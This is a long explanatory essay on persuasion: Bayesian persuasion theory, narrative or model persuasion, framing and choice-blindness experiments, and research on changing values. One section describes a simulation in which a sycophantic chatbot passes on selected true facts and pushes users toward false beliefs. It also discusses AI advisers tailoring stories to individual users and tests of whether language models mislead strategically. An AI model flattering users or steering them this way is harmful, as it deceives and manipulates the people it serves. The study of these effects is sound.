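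Bayes's rule limits the prosecutor. Whatever he investigates, the judge's beliefs must average out at the 0.3 she started with (here, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). He can make her more suspicious of some defendants only by making her less suspicious of others, but this doesn't hurt him because she would have acquitted those others anyway. This kind of persuasion works best on yes-or-no choices. If the judge instead imposed a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same under every investigation and he could gain nothing.

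The judge's values also limit the prosecutor. If she convicts only when she is at least 90 per cent sure, he can get only about 3 innocent defendants convicted along with the 30 guilty ones, so a third of defendants go to prison instead of 60 per cent. In both cases the conviction rate is her initial belief that a defendant is guilty divided by the level of belief she requires to convict. The same rule applies to Ruth, who, on the figures used earlier, takes the train once she is at least 30 per cent confident that it is the safer option. If she is now 15 per cent confident, a railway that commissions a study designed like the prosecutor's has an even chance (0.15 divided by 0.3) of getting her onto the train. By her own scoring, she will on average be no better off than without the study.

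Salespeople can use the same method. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car dealer who tells some customers frankly that a model is not for them. The others then trust him more, ideally just enough to buy.

### When the receiver does not know what was left out

The 60 per cent depends on the order of events set out in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019). The sender commits to an investigation, the receiver sees which one it is, and then the result arrives. American prosecutors come fairly close to meeting these conditions, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that they must disclose evidence favourable to the accused. Drug companies that register their trials in advance also come close.

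Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcome would be the same even if the prosecutor could hold back results, provided that the judge knows which tests he ran and can verify whatever he shows her. If she knows that he ran a DNA test and he doesn't mention the result, she can draw her own conclusion.

Selectively reported evidence is harder for a receiver to judge if she doesn't know how many tests were run. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) covers a sender who gathers evidence privately and chooses what to disclose, while the receiver is unsure how many experiments he could run. Under general conditions, he can still do as well as a prosecutor who commits in advance. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that he may do less well if full disclosure would serve him worse than commitment would and the receiver is uncertain enough about his capacity for further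 experiments. He can't do better than the prosecutor in either case, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the gain of a sender who commits is an upper bound for every kind of communication with a rational receiver who understands the situation.

A receiver who makes no allowance for omissions has no such protection. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a woman who wonders whether vaccines are dangerous and talks it over with a sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that tends to agree with its user. In the simulation vaccines are safe. Each round brings two news items, each with a 3/5 chance of being reassuring and a 2/5 chance of being worrying, and the chatbot passes on one of them. If it picked at random, she would get a worrying item 40 per cent of the time. If it looks for a true item that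 supports the fear she has just voiced, it finds one whenever at least one of the two is worrying, and the chance of that is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{5}\right)^2 = 0.64$$

She assumes each item was picked at random. As long as she keeps voicing the fear, worrying items outnumber reassuring ones by nearly two to one, so she becomes more confident in a false belief even though every headline she reads is true.

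Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 such conversations, of 100 rounds each, at every level of sycophancy. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, users became 99 per cent sure of the false claim significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Warning the users greatly reduced this effect but did not remove it. Selected truths misled warned users more than fabrications did, probably because selection is harder to detect statistically. The probabilities in the simulation are arbitrary, so the pattern matters more than the rates. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a similar effect in people. When an AI system gave people examples that fitted their guess about a rule for numbers, they discovered the true rule less often and felt more confident than people who saw random examples.

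### Supplying the interpretation

Often everyone already has the facts and argues about what they mean. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) call this model persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade*. A model here is a narrative, defined formally as a claim about how likely the known facts would be under each possible state of the world. They assume that people rarely think up such narratives themselves but can judge the ones they hear, and that they adopt whichever one makes the known facts most probable.

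Their main example is an investor considering an entrepreneur's sixth company. The first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. Before looking at the record, the investor thought every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the success rate is the same for all the companies, Bayes's rule gives the sixth a 57 per cent chance of success, or (3 + 1)/(5 + 2). A persuader who wants her to invest says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. That would make the chance 80 per cent, or (3 + 1)/(3 + 2).

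To choose between the stories, the investor works out how probable each of them makes the record, averaging over the possible success rates $\theta$:

$$\text{One rate throughout: } \int_0^1 \theta^3(1-\theta)^2\,d\theta = \tfrac{1}{60} \approx 1.7\%$$

$$\text{A change after two: } \int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\,d\theta \times \int_0^1 \theta^3\,d\theta = \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{4} \approx 8.3\%$$

The persuader's story fits five times better, and she adopts it even if the entrepreneur never changed at all.

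Much of that advantage comes from choosing the turning point after seeing the results. There were four possible turning points, and if the investor averaged over all of them, the fit would be 3.8 per cent and the advantage a little over two to one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people don't make this correction, and point out that even social scientists struggle to.

They apply the same reasoning to the management book *Good to Great* (2001), in which Jim Collins picked 11 companies after their shares had done very well for fifteen years and explained what had changed in them. Over the thirty years Collins studied, a story in which the companies changed fits the share prices eight times better than one in which their average returns stayed constant. In the nearly twenty years after publication, the companies did slightly worse than the market, and when those years are included, the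 story of change fits 25 per cent worse than the story of constant returns.

### Fit against movement

A persuader can't sell just any story. Under whatever story a person adopts, Bayes's rule says that

$$\frac{\text{new belief in a possibility}}{\text{old belief in it}} = \frac{P(\text{facts} \mid \text{possibility})}{P(\text{facts})} \leq \frac{1}{P(\text{facts})}$$

since no probability exceeds 1. A story that makes the facts unsurprising can't move beliefs far, and a story that moves beliefs far has to make the facts look surprising, which makes it easier to reject.

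Pat, an investor, thinks that 20 per cent of managed funds are good, and he will invest in a fund if he is at least 50 per cent sure it is good. One fund had high returns last year. Pat believes that good funds have high returns 75 per cent of the time and bad funds 25 per cent of the time, so the probability of high returns was 35 per cent. His confidence that this fund is good rises to 43 per cent, which is still too low for him to invest.

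His broker could claim that only good funds ever have high returns. If Pat believed this, he would be certain that the fund is good. But under this claim, high returns had only a 20 per cent chance of happening. Pat's own view fits the returns better, so he dismisses the claim as too good to be true. The broker does better to say that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 19 per cent of the time. This fits the returns very slightly better than Pat's own view and raises his confidence that the fund is good to 57 per cent, so he invests. If his confidence had started at 10 per cent, no story could have persuaded him to invest.

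Unlike the prosecutor's investigations, stories can leave people worse off on average than if nobody had spoken to them, because people's average belief afterwards no longer has to equal the one they started with. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) shows how a politician can exploit this by spreading two stories before an election, one that the count is honest and another that his enemies have rigged it. Suppose a voter is 60 per cent sure that he is the people's real choice. Under the honest story, the count declares him the winner with probability 0.9 if he is the real choice and 0.1 if he isn't. Under the rigged story, it declares him the loser with probability 0.9 if he is the real choice and 0.5 if he isn't. If he wins, the honest story fits the result better and her confidence rises to 93 per cent. If he loses, the rigged story fits better and her confidence rises to 73 per cent. Aina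 finds that voters who begin at 50–50 are the easiest to manipulate.

People could demand more of a story than a good fit with the data. *Causal Persuasion* (2026), which deals with stories about cause and effect, contrasts naive receivers, who accept any story consistent with the data, with sophisticated ones, who accept a story only if the data rule out every alternative. If a railway told Ruth that train commuters are calmer because they take the train, a sophisticated Ruth would not accept this, because calm people may simply prefer trains. But Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that if people hold biased persuaders to a stricter standard of fit, they also respond less to the data itself.

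### Rival persuaders

Hearing from both sides may not help a listener reach the truth. Theory suggests that the truth comes out when rivals compete by choosing what evidence to produce, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam get a different result when rivals compete by interpreting the evidence. Suppose one persuader wants the investor to back the entrepreneur and another wants her not to. Each can beat the other's story with one that fits the record better. The contest ends with a story on which the record was bound to happen, so the investor learns nothing from the record and returns to the 50 per cent she began with. Similarly, a jury that is open to any reading of the evidence will reach the verdict it would have reached without hearing any.

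This requires persuaders with opposed interests and facts that are open to interpretation. Clear evidence still influences people, and the more of it they have, the less any persuader can sway them.

Telling the exact truth may also be a poor way to help people hold accurate beliefs. An honest adviser who admits that the entrepreneur's record is partly luck offers a story with a fit of only 1.7 per cent. If the investor is willing to consider any story, a rival can then persuade her to raise her forecast to 99 per cent. A neater but untrue story that leads to the same correct forecast as the honest one fits 29 times better, and would stop the rival from raising her forecast above 76 per cent.

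### Why private messages do more

Pat's broker has another client, Oscar, who thinks that 40 per cent of managed funds are good. Oscar believes that good and bad funds alike have high returns 64 per cent of the time, so he learns nothing from past returns. Like Pat, he invests at 50 per cent. The broker has two stories, and in both, good funds always have high returns.

| What the broker says about bad funds | Pat | Oscar |
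|---|---|---|
| They have high returns 19% of the time | Accepts it, rises to 57%, invests | Rejects it because his own view fits better, stays at 40% |
| They have high returns 41% of the time | Accepts it, rises only to 38%, does not invest | Accepts it, rises to 62%, invests |

In private conversations, the broker can tell each client the story that persuades him. In a newsletter to both, he persuades only one of them. Printing both stories doesn't help, because Pat would adopt the one about 41 per cent, which fits better. Public persuasion can also backfire. If Pat had started at 25 per cent, his own view would have brought him to exactly 50 per cent and he would have invested unprompted, but hearing the story meant for Oscar would have led him not to invest.

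Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that, in a setting like this, a single message can persuade both clients if they share either their starting beliefs or the way they would read the facts on their own.

A persuader also does better by knowing what people value. In a hypothetical court, half the judges convict when they are 50 per cent confident of guilt and half when they are 90 per cent confident. A prosecutor who can't tell them apart does best by meeting the strict judges' standard, and a third of defendants are convicted. If he can tell them apart, lenient judges convict 60 per cent of defendants and strict ones 33 per cent, or 47 per cent overall. He gains the extra convictions entirely by knowing each judge's values, without trying to change them.

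### An AI system as the adviser

A conversational AI system talks to people one at a time and hears their doubts before it answers, so it could tailor its messages as Pat's broker does. It can also search through more material than a person can, and even 20 true facts allow over a million possible selections. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) shows that choosing which facts to disclose and choosing a story for known facts are the same mathematical problem, and that it is computationally hard. If finding a persuasive story is hard but checking that it fits the facts is easy, people have good reason to accept stories from others, and a system with more computing power has an advantage over them.

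It is less clear whether such a system resembles the prosecutor. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Truthful AI Advisors* that it doesn't, because it sees the relevant information before it speaks and can't commit to a policy that others can verify. One could answer that a deployed model does follow a fixed policy, which an auditor could measure over thousands of conversations, much as employers learn how generously a school grades. Users can't measure it themselves, since each sees only her own conversation.

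None of these theories shows how often or how strongly AI systems steer people. The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants because Kamenica and Gentzkow chose a starting belief of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5. In model persuasion, the result also depends on which stories a person will entertain, which the theory takes as given. Only experiments can supply those numbers for real people.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether AI systems take the opportunity to mislead. Each of eight models saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent one message to a receiver who wanted to guess it. Under the instructions, the best outcome for the model was a guess slightly above the truth. Theory predicts vague messages, because a receiver who trusted precise ones would always guess too high. With a bias of 0.12, meaning the model prefers a guess 0.12 above the truth, the most the receiver can learn in equilibrium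 is whether the number is above or below 0.26.

The models were far more open than the theory predicts. They typically stated the true number plus their bias. On a scale where 1 means the messages reveal everything, they averaged 0.82 at the largest bias, against a predicted 0.18. (The average leaves out one model that often broke the required format.) Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. But when the prompt stated how many intervals the theory allows, the newer reasoning models gave a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, so they were able to be strategically vague, though they mostly weren't without that hint.

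That openness helps only a receiver who knows about the bias and can subtract it. Someone who took the number at face value would guess 0.12 too high. The test was also much simpler than real advice, with one number, one message and a stated bias. An assistant that learned in training to favour some answers may have no stated bias to subtract.

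## Experiments on framing, narratives and value change

Experimenters can test how much persuasion changes people, and sometimes what it changes. They have reworded questions, lied to people about their own opinions, told slanted stories about public data, and run half-hour exercises meant to make people care more about others. Few of these experiments measured both preferences and values in the same people, so it often takes care to tell which changed.

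### The disease problem

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Both groups had the same options, worded differently, but 72 per cent of the first group chose the sure option, compared with 22 per cent of the second.

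Each student saw only one version, so no individual contradicted herself. But Tversky and Kahneman's two groups should have been much alike, so if all the students had settled rankings of the programmes, about the same share of each group would have taken the sure option. If some people always take the sure option, some always gamble, and the rest follow the wording, then, sampling error aside, at least 72 − 22 = 50 per cent must follow the wording. So about half of these students had no ranking that held under both descriptions.

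It would be odd to say that the respondents' values differed, since a change of verb doesn't make people care less about lives. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation assumes that people evaluate outcomes in the same way under both wordings. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and they avoid risk when they see gains and accept it when they see losses. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, and "die" sets it at none. Dietrich and List's theory of salience could explain the result in a similar way. Both explanations hold something fixed, but it can't be the ranking of fully described outcomes that the standard model of rational choice holds fixed, because the outcomes here are identical.

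The psychologist David Mandel suspected that the effect arose because readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two versions no longer describe the same programmes. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, a post on their blog Data Colada, repeated the experiment with wording that ruled out this reading and still found the effect. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists four successful repeats of findings from the 1981 paper. One of them, run during the Covid pandemic, found the effect for real diseases as well as invented ones. The largest, with more than 7,200 people, tested a different problem from the same paper, about whether to drive across town for a discount. A 2014 project gave the disease problem to about 6,000 people and found an effect roughly half the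 size of the original.

Rewording also affects moral judgments. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in which researchers described the same act in positive or negative terms, for instance by counting lives saved or lives lost. When different people saw each version, the average effect was *d* = 0.50, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by half a standard deviation. At that size, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 69 per cent of the other group. They also found signs that journals had favoured studies that found an effect, so the true effect is probably smaller.

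All these choices were hypothetical, and people may answer carelessly when no lives depend on the answer. But carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people who saw both versions and noticed the conflict often still wanted the sure option in one and the gamble in the other. They had no separate ranking of the options to resolve the conflict.

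### Bets that people choose but price lower

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had found a similar instability ten years earlier, this time without changing the description of the options at all. They offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1
- a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2

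When offered a safer bet and a long shot, each worth about $3.95 on average, many people prefer to play the safer one. Yet when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put a higher price on the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

A person with this inconsistency loses money if someone exploits it. Suppose a woman values the safer bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5, but would choose the safer bet over the long shot. She owns the safer bet. A trader buys it from her for $3.75, sells her the long shot for $4.75, and then lets her swap the long shot for the safer bet. She has agreed to every trade and ends up with the bet she started with and a dollar less.

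The effect persisted when real money was at stake. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit it by paying people according to their answers, but they confirmed it instead.

A common explanation is that the question directs people's attention. People asked for a price in dollars start from the dollar prize and don't adjust enough for the odds, while people asked to choose give the odds more weight. If so, neither answer reflects a ranking they already had. Slovic later argued that people often construct their preferences while answering. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes a strong version of this view, in which the act of choosing helps to create the preference and some choices reflect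 purely arbitrary influences. In a milder version, people calculate their preferences to some degree when they choose, and the research question is how much they calculate and from what.

If people construct their preferences when asked, framing looks less like a change of mind. If a voter had no ranking of two disease programmes until a pollster asked, the wording gave her a preference rather than replacing one. Whoever asks first would then have more power over her. But framing experiments of this kind provide little evidence about whether an outsider can overturn what a person already wants. To test that, researchers need to record a person's opinion beforehand and again some time afterwards.

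### Defending an opinion one never gave

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then presented the rejected face as the one they had picked and asked for their reasons. Participants often failed to notice the switch and explained a choice they had not made. Researchers have since found this effect, called choice blindness, with tastes in a supermarket, financial decisions and eyewitness testimony.

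Strandberg and colleagues tried it on political opinions. They recruited 150 people, mostly young, on the campus of Lund University in Sweden, and analysed the answers of 140. Each participant marked on a tablet, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with twelve policy proposals, such as the state taking over schools from local councils. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with them, after the software had secretly moved two of the four to the other side of the midpoint. Half of the participants only read out their position, while the rest also explained it. Anyone who noticed something wrong could correct the answer. Participants rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

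Participants corrected 48 per cent of the answers that the software had altered and accepted the others as their own. For the accepted answers, 73 per cent of new ratings given a few minutes later were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original answer, as were 41 per cent of those given after a week. For unaltered answers, the figures were 11 and 12 per cent. A repeat with 232 people gave similar results, with 47 per cent of accepted answers still reversed after a week.

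These percentages overstate how well the method works, because participants in effect selected which alterations to accept, and they had already been less confident about those opinions. The software chose at random which answers to alter, so the fair comparison is between all the altered answers and all the untouched ones. In both experiments, participants' views on the altered answers moved about 12 or 13 points further towards the false position within minutes than their views on the untouched ones, and the difference was still some 5 to 7 points more than a week later. The shift is modest, but it came from one brief exchange that contained no arguments or facts about the policy.

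Strandberg and colleagues also conclude that giving reasons for a false opinion entrenches it. Among the altered answers that participants accepted, people who had explained their answer shifted about 30 points at first and 20 after a week, compared with 20 and 10 for people who had only confirmed it. This comparison has the same selection problem, because the people who had to explain themselves corrected more of the alterations. Across all the altered answers, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant in either experiment.

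People were more likely to correct an answer when they had been confident about it and when it was far from the midpoint. In the repeat, people who did well on a short test of careful reasoning caught more of the alterations, but people more involved in politics did not. *Correction of manipulated responses in the choice blindness paradigm* (Strandberg, Hall and colleagues, 2019) found that participants corrected 58 per cent of alterations, and that only the extremity of an opinion predicted whether they corrected it.

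These people had fairly stable opinions that nevertheless changed when somebody misreported them. *How to change the opinion on opinion change*, a report by the Swedish foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond on research it funded, says that the shifts persisted, which suggests that something real changed. The untouched answers are stronger evidence. On average they barely moved in a week, which would not happen if the opinions were so shallow as to be nearly random.

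Strandberg and colleagues don't think the participants were irrational. People partly learn what they think by observing what they have said and done, much as they learn what others think. Suppose a friend Ruth trusts tells her, wrongly, that she spent last summer praising the train. Ruth has learned nothing about trains, but if she can't remember why she would have said so, she may reasonably suppose she had good reasons, and like the train a little more. Her new preference would rest on a belief about herself, a kind of belief that economic models of information seldom include.

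Participants believed the altered answers were their own, so the wish to please an experimenter is a weaker explanation than in most persuasion studies. They may still have wanted to look consistent with what they had just said aloud, though that pressure should fade over a week. It is unknown whether the method works on basic values. Strandberg and colleagues propose testing whether people would become more altruistic or patriotic if they came to believe they already were, and note that little is known about how such false beliefs would affect later behaviour.

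### Explaining data that everyone can see

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory of model persuasion with human advisers and investors. An investor sees ten years of results for an imaginary company, each year marked as a success or a failure. She knows that the company changed its chief executive once, and that the chance of success was constant before the change and constant after it. She has to estimate the chance of success under the current chief executive. An adviser sends her a message giving the year of the change and the chance of success before and after it. Some advisers gain if her estimate is high, some if it is low, and some if it is accurate, and she doesn't know which kind she has.

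In one example, the chance of success actually fell from 66 to 50 per cent in year 6. An adviser who wants the investor to be optimistic can say instead that it rose from 33 to 72 per cent in year 3. Only the 72 per cent matters to the investor, but the changed date and earlier chance make it believable.

The advisers moved investors' estimates in the direction that suited the advisers, even when investors knew that the advisers had no more information than they did. Stories that fitted the ten results better moved the estimates further. To test whether the fit was the cause, Barron and Fries gave investors two stories to choose between and worsened the fit of one. Investors then chose that story less often. Advisers seemed to understand this, since they adjusted the harmless parts of their stories to make the slanted part fit the results. When investors had to choose between the true account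 and one that an adviser had made up, they picked the adviser's 49 per cent of the time. Barron and Fries also tried three changes to the set-up that might have protected investors, but none brought the average estimate closer to the truth.

With only ten yes-or-no results, the true process is often not the one that fits best, so careful investors, not just gullible ones, could easily prefer a false story. The experiment changed investors' beliefs but could not have changed their goal, because the design fixed it as making an accurate estimate. If an investor went on to buy shares because of the story, her preference for them would clearly be a derived one.

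### New arguments for old values

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy in terms of values that its opponents already hold. Feinberg and Willer (2015) tested it in six studies of Americans, on same-sex marriage, universal health care, military spending and making English the official language. Conservatives were more willing to support universal health care when the argument appealed to purity, warning that people without insurance spread disease, than when it appealed to fairness. Liberals were more open to high military spending when they read that the armed forces help poor people escape inequality.

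Few people appeal to their opponents' moral values unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, only 9 per cent appealed to values that conservatives particularly hold. Among conservatives asked to persuade liberals to support English as the official language, 8 per cent appealed to liberal values. Feinberg and Willer suggest that advocates' own moral convictions make this kind of argument harder.

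The same approach works on opinions of politicians. In *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, conservatives who read that Donald Trump had been disloyal to his country supported him less than conservatives who read that he had treated people unfairly. Liberals supported Hillary Clinton less when the criticism they read was about fairness than when it was about loyalty.

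Feinberg and Willer's analysis suggests that reframed arguments worked because readers came to see the policy as fitting their own values better. The fixed-values thesis predicts this. Suppose Ruth doesn't care much about the climate, so she isn't persuaded when a friend tells her the train is better for it. Another friend then points out that a season ticket would free her from parking and repairs. Ruth has always wanted independence, and now the train seems to offer some.

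The evidence for that reading is weaker than it first appears. The purity argument combines a factual claim, that uninsured people spread disease, with an appeal to a value. Readers who were persuaded may have responded to the fact, or the message may have made purity more salient for a few minutes. They may also have come to care slightly more about purity, and ruling that out would require measuring their values before and after. Opinions collected just after a short text also don't show whether the new support would survive the next opposing argument. Later trials, with larger samples, have used AI systems for moral framing.

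### Rokeach's self-confrontation method

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to change people's values directly. He thought that an attitude changed on its own would gradually revert to fit the person's values, whereas a change in values would also change attitudes and behaviour. His survey asks people to rank 18 broad goals, including freedom, equality, happiness and family security, by their importance as guiding principles in their lives.

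Students at Michigan State University first ranked the goals. Rokeach then showed them how fellow students with different positions on civil rights had ranked two of the 18, with 1 as the most important:

| Position on civil rights | Freedom | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, and had taken part in demonstrations | 6 | 5 |
| Sympathetic, but had not taken part | 1 | 11 |
| Not sympathetic | 2 | 17 |

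Rokeach suggested that perhaps those who opposed civil rights cared a great deal about their own freedom and were indifferent to other people's. A student who had ranked freedom near the top and equality near the bottom could see that this might describe him. Rokeach expected the discomfort to make the student reorder his values.

After this single session, students ranked equality and freedom higher and viewed civil rights more favourably, and the differences were still measurable up to seventeen months later. Months after the session, they were also more likely than the control group to respond to a letter from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, inviting them to join. They had no reason to connect the letter with the experiment, so a wish to please the experimenter is unlikely to explain the difference.

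These results are among the strongest evidence against the weak form of the fixed-values thesis, which implies that a brief event should not change a basic value for so long. They are also directly relevant to how selected information influences people. The table was accurate, but Rokeach chose which two of the 18 values to show and supplied the interpretation.

McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, a thesis written under Rokeach, tested which parts of the method mattered. The full version gives students their own rankings, their peers' rankings, and the experimenter's interpretation. McLellan randomly assigned 300 students to the full version, to one of three versions that each left out one part, or to a control group, and measured their values again four weeks later. The method still worked without the student's own rankings. Without the peers'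 rankings, or without the interpretation, students' rankings of equality and freedom did not change significantly.

McLellan took the failures as a sign that mere suggestion can't produce even the appearance of changed values. That is a fair reply to the charge that students were only giving the expected answers, but the pattern also fits another explanation. The two pieces that mattered tell students what people like them think and which of those people look selfish, and students may have ranked equality higher to avoid looking selfish themselves. A 1972 test at the same university also suggests this. When the argument used labour unions and happiness in place of civil rights and freedom, it changed no attitude or value. When it kept civil rights and replaced only freedom with happiness, equality rose and stayed higher for six weeks. If discovering an inconsistency were enough, the version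 about labour unions should have worked too. The method seems to have needed a topic on which American students around 1970 were ashamed to seem selfish.

Rokeach later tested the method outside the university. *The great American values test* (Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, 1984) describes a half-hour television programme, presented by the actor Ed Asner, that told viewers how Americans rank their values and invited them to compare their own. Stations in one part of Washington State broadcast it in 1979, and a nearby city that did not receive it served as a control. Viewers who watched without interruption later ranked some of the programme's target values higher and gave more money when organisations working for related causes wrote to ask for it. Field experiments that measure behaviour are rare in this subject. But viewers chose whether to watch to the end, and those who did may have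 been the most ready to respond.

### Later attempts with Schwartz's values

Since the 1990s most experimenters have used Schwartz's list of values. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments from 14 articles. More than half aimed only at raising self-transcendence, the values that cover concern for others. Participants were mostly students and mostly women. The experiments generally reported a significant change, and where the review could give an effect size, it was small to medium.

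| What participants did | Who took part | Change in values | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour of reading and writing about helping others | 36 Israeli students | Self-transcendence rose, *d* = 0.53 | None |
| A repeat of that exercise | 58 Israeli students | Self-transcendence rose, *d* = 0.43 | Four weeks |
| Watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* | 154 German adolescents aged 13 to 15 | Universalism rose, *d* = 0.40; conservation fell, *d* = 0.53 | None |
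| Wrote arguments for or against equality, then read an attack on it | 75 British students | Equality rated higher than in a control group, *d* = 0.57 | None |
| Looked at pictures of Western or Chinese culture | 179 students in China | Self-focused values rose after Western pictures, *d* = 0.40; socially focused values after Chinese ones, *d* = 0.43 | None |

These effects are about as large as the average framing effect on moral judgments, which is some evidence against the view that values are much harder to change than preferences. But a comparison across different studies, measures and samples proves little, and only two of the studies followed participants for weeks after the treatment to check whether the changes lasted. One is the study in the table with a four-week check. In the other, a Japanese researcher had people imagine how they would feel if they achieved each of their values.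 They immediately rated the values as more important, but three months later their ratings were still higher for only three: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suspect that political messages in Japan at the time had kept ratings of the last two higher.

The Israeli exercise shows why demand effects, in which participants guess what the experimenter hopes to find and go along with it, are a serious concern. Students read about the benefits of caring for others, ticked off helpful things they had done, and wrote an essay persuading others that benevolence matters. They then rated how much benevolence mattered to them, and few could have missed the purpose. But in a separate test with 46 students, those who had done the exercise were also more likely to behave helpfully (*d* = 0.64), which takes more effort than giving a rating.

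Another check uses Schwartz's circle. In a British experiment based on Rokeach's method, 175 students compared their own value ranking with an invented ranking by their peers. They then gave more importance to the values that the invented ranking favoured and less to those on the opposite side of the circle. Someone who only wanted to oblige would have had no particular reason to downgrade the opposite values, so the result suggests that the students really were rethinking their priorities, at least briefly.

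Other experiments fit the theory less well. Russo et al. had 84 Italian high-school pupils complete four tasks during the pandemic meant to promote helping others. Compared with 56 pupils in a control group, they came to care more about tradition, conformity and security, but not about benevolence or universalism. The proposed explanation is that in a pandemic people helped others mainly by following rules. This may be right, but nobody had predicted it. *Genetically Modified Foods, Personal Values, Perceptions of Morality*, a thesis that used self-confrontation, found changes in power and self-transcendence in one group but no sign of the wider pattern that Schwartz's theory predicts. Results like this tend to stay in university repositories. The review covered only journal articles, and it includes a caveat that it may be too optimistic for that reason.

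Bardi and Goodwin, whose model of value change several of these experiments used, count any change in how a person rates or ranks a value, including a temporary one. By that definition, a film clip that raises a score for ten minutes has changed a value, though in the everyday sense it may only have brought the value to mind. In an experiment reported in *The multiple self and psychological openness*, about 230 people did a task that led them to think of themselves either as having many sides or as a single, unified person. The "many sides" group scored higher on openness to change (*d* = 0.27) and on self-transcendence (*d* = 0.39), although the task gave them no reason to value either. It is therefore hard to read a similar rise after half an hour of persuasion as a lasting change of priorities.

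The largest changes in the review came from circumstances rather than messages. Four volunteers spent 180 days sealed in a simulated space habitat in China, during which their universalism fell and their benevolence rose, each by about two standard deviations. Russo and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new situation may be the most effective way to change values. The idea is plausible, but a study of four people without a control group can't establish it.

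Drugs are another way to influence people without argument. *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* reports on 89 healthy volunteers randomly given a single dose of psilocybin or an inert placebo. Those who took the drug reported more appreciation for life and more concern for others than the placebo group, both after eight days and after 85. Strohmaier and Messerli had this sort of case in mind when they argued that whatever acts on the brain can act on what a person wants. But the volunteers rated on a questionnaire how much they thought they had changed, and anyone who has taken a strong dose of psilocybin knows that it wasn't the placebo. Some volunteers may have reported changes in their values because they expected a profound experience to cause them.

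## Surveys that follow people's values over years

Laboratory experiments seldom follow participants for more than a few weeks. In panel surveys, the same people answer the same questions repeatedly over a decade or more. That is long enough to detect lasting change, but researchers don't control what happens to respondents between interviews.

In these surveys, stability can mean that a group's average stays the same or that people keep their rank within the group. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tom rate the importance of security at 5, 4 and 3 out of 6, and ten years later at 4, 3 and 2. The average has fallen by a point, but the three are still in the same order, so their rank-order stability is perfect, with a correlation of 1. If their ratings had instead moved to 3, 4 and 5, the average would be the same, but the order would have reversed and the correlation would be −1. A report that a nation's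 values have not changed is usually about the average, which can stay the same while many individuals change.

### How far values move in adulthood

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* draws on two German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years. Respondents in one panel were about 28 on average in 1999 and answered again every three and a half years. From one round to the next, their scores on Schwartz's four broad groups of values correlated at roughly 0.54 to 0.69. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.6 means that, of two respondents picked at random, the one who cared more about openness to change in one round would still care more in the next about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Fewer than 200 people answered in each pair of rounds, so small differences between these correlations mean little.

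*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* covers 10,860 people over 11 years. On average, those who joined before their fifties moved towards values concerned with other people, after which their values mostly settled. Only two values changed among older respondents. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* follows 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 through seven rounds in 12 years. Most of the change was among Millennials. Slow change of this kind is evidence against only the strong form of the claim that values are fixed.

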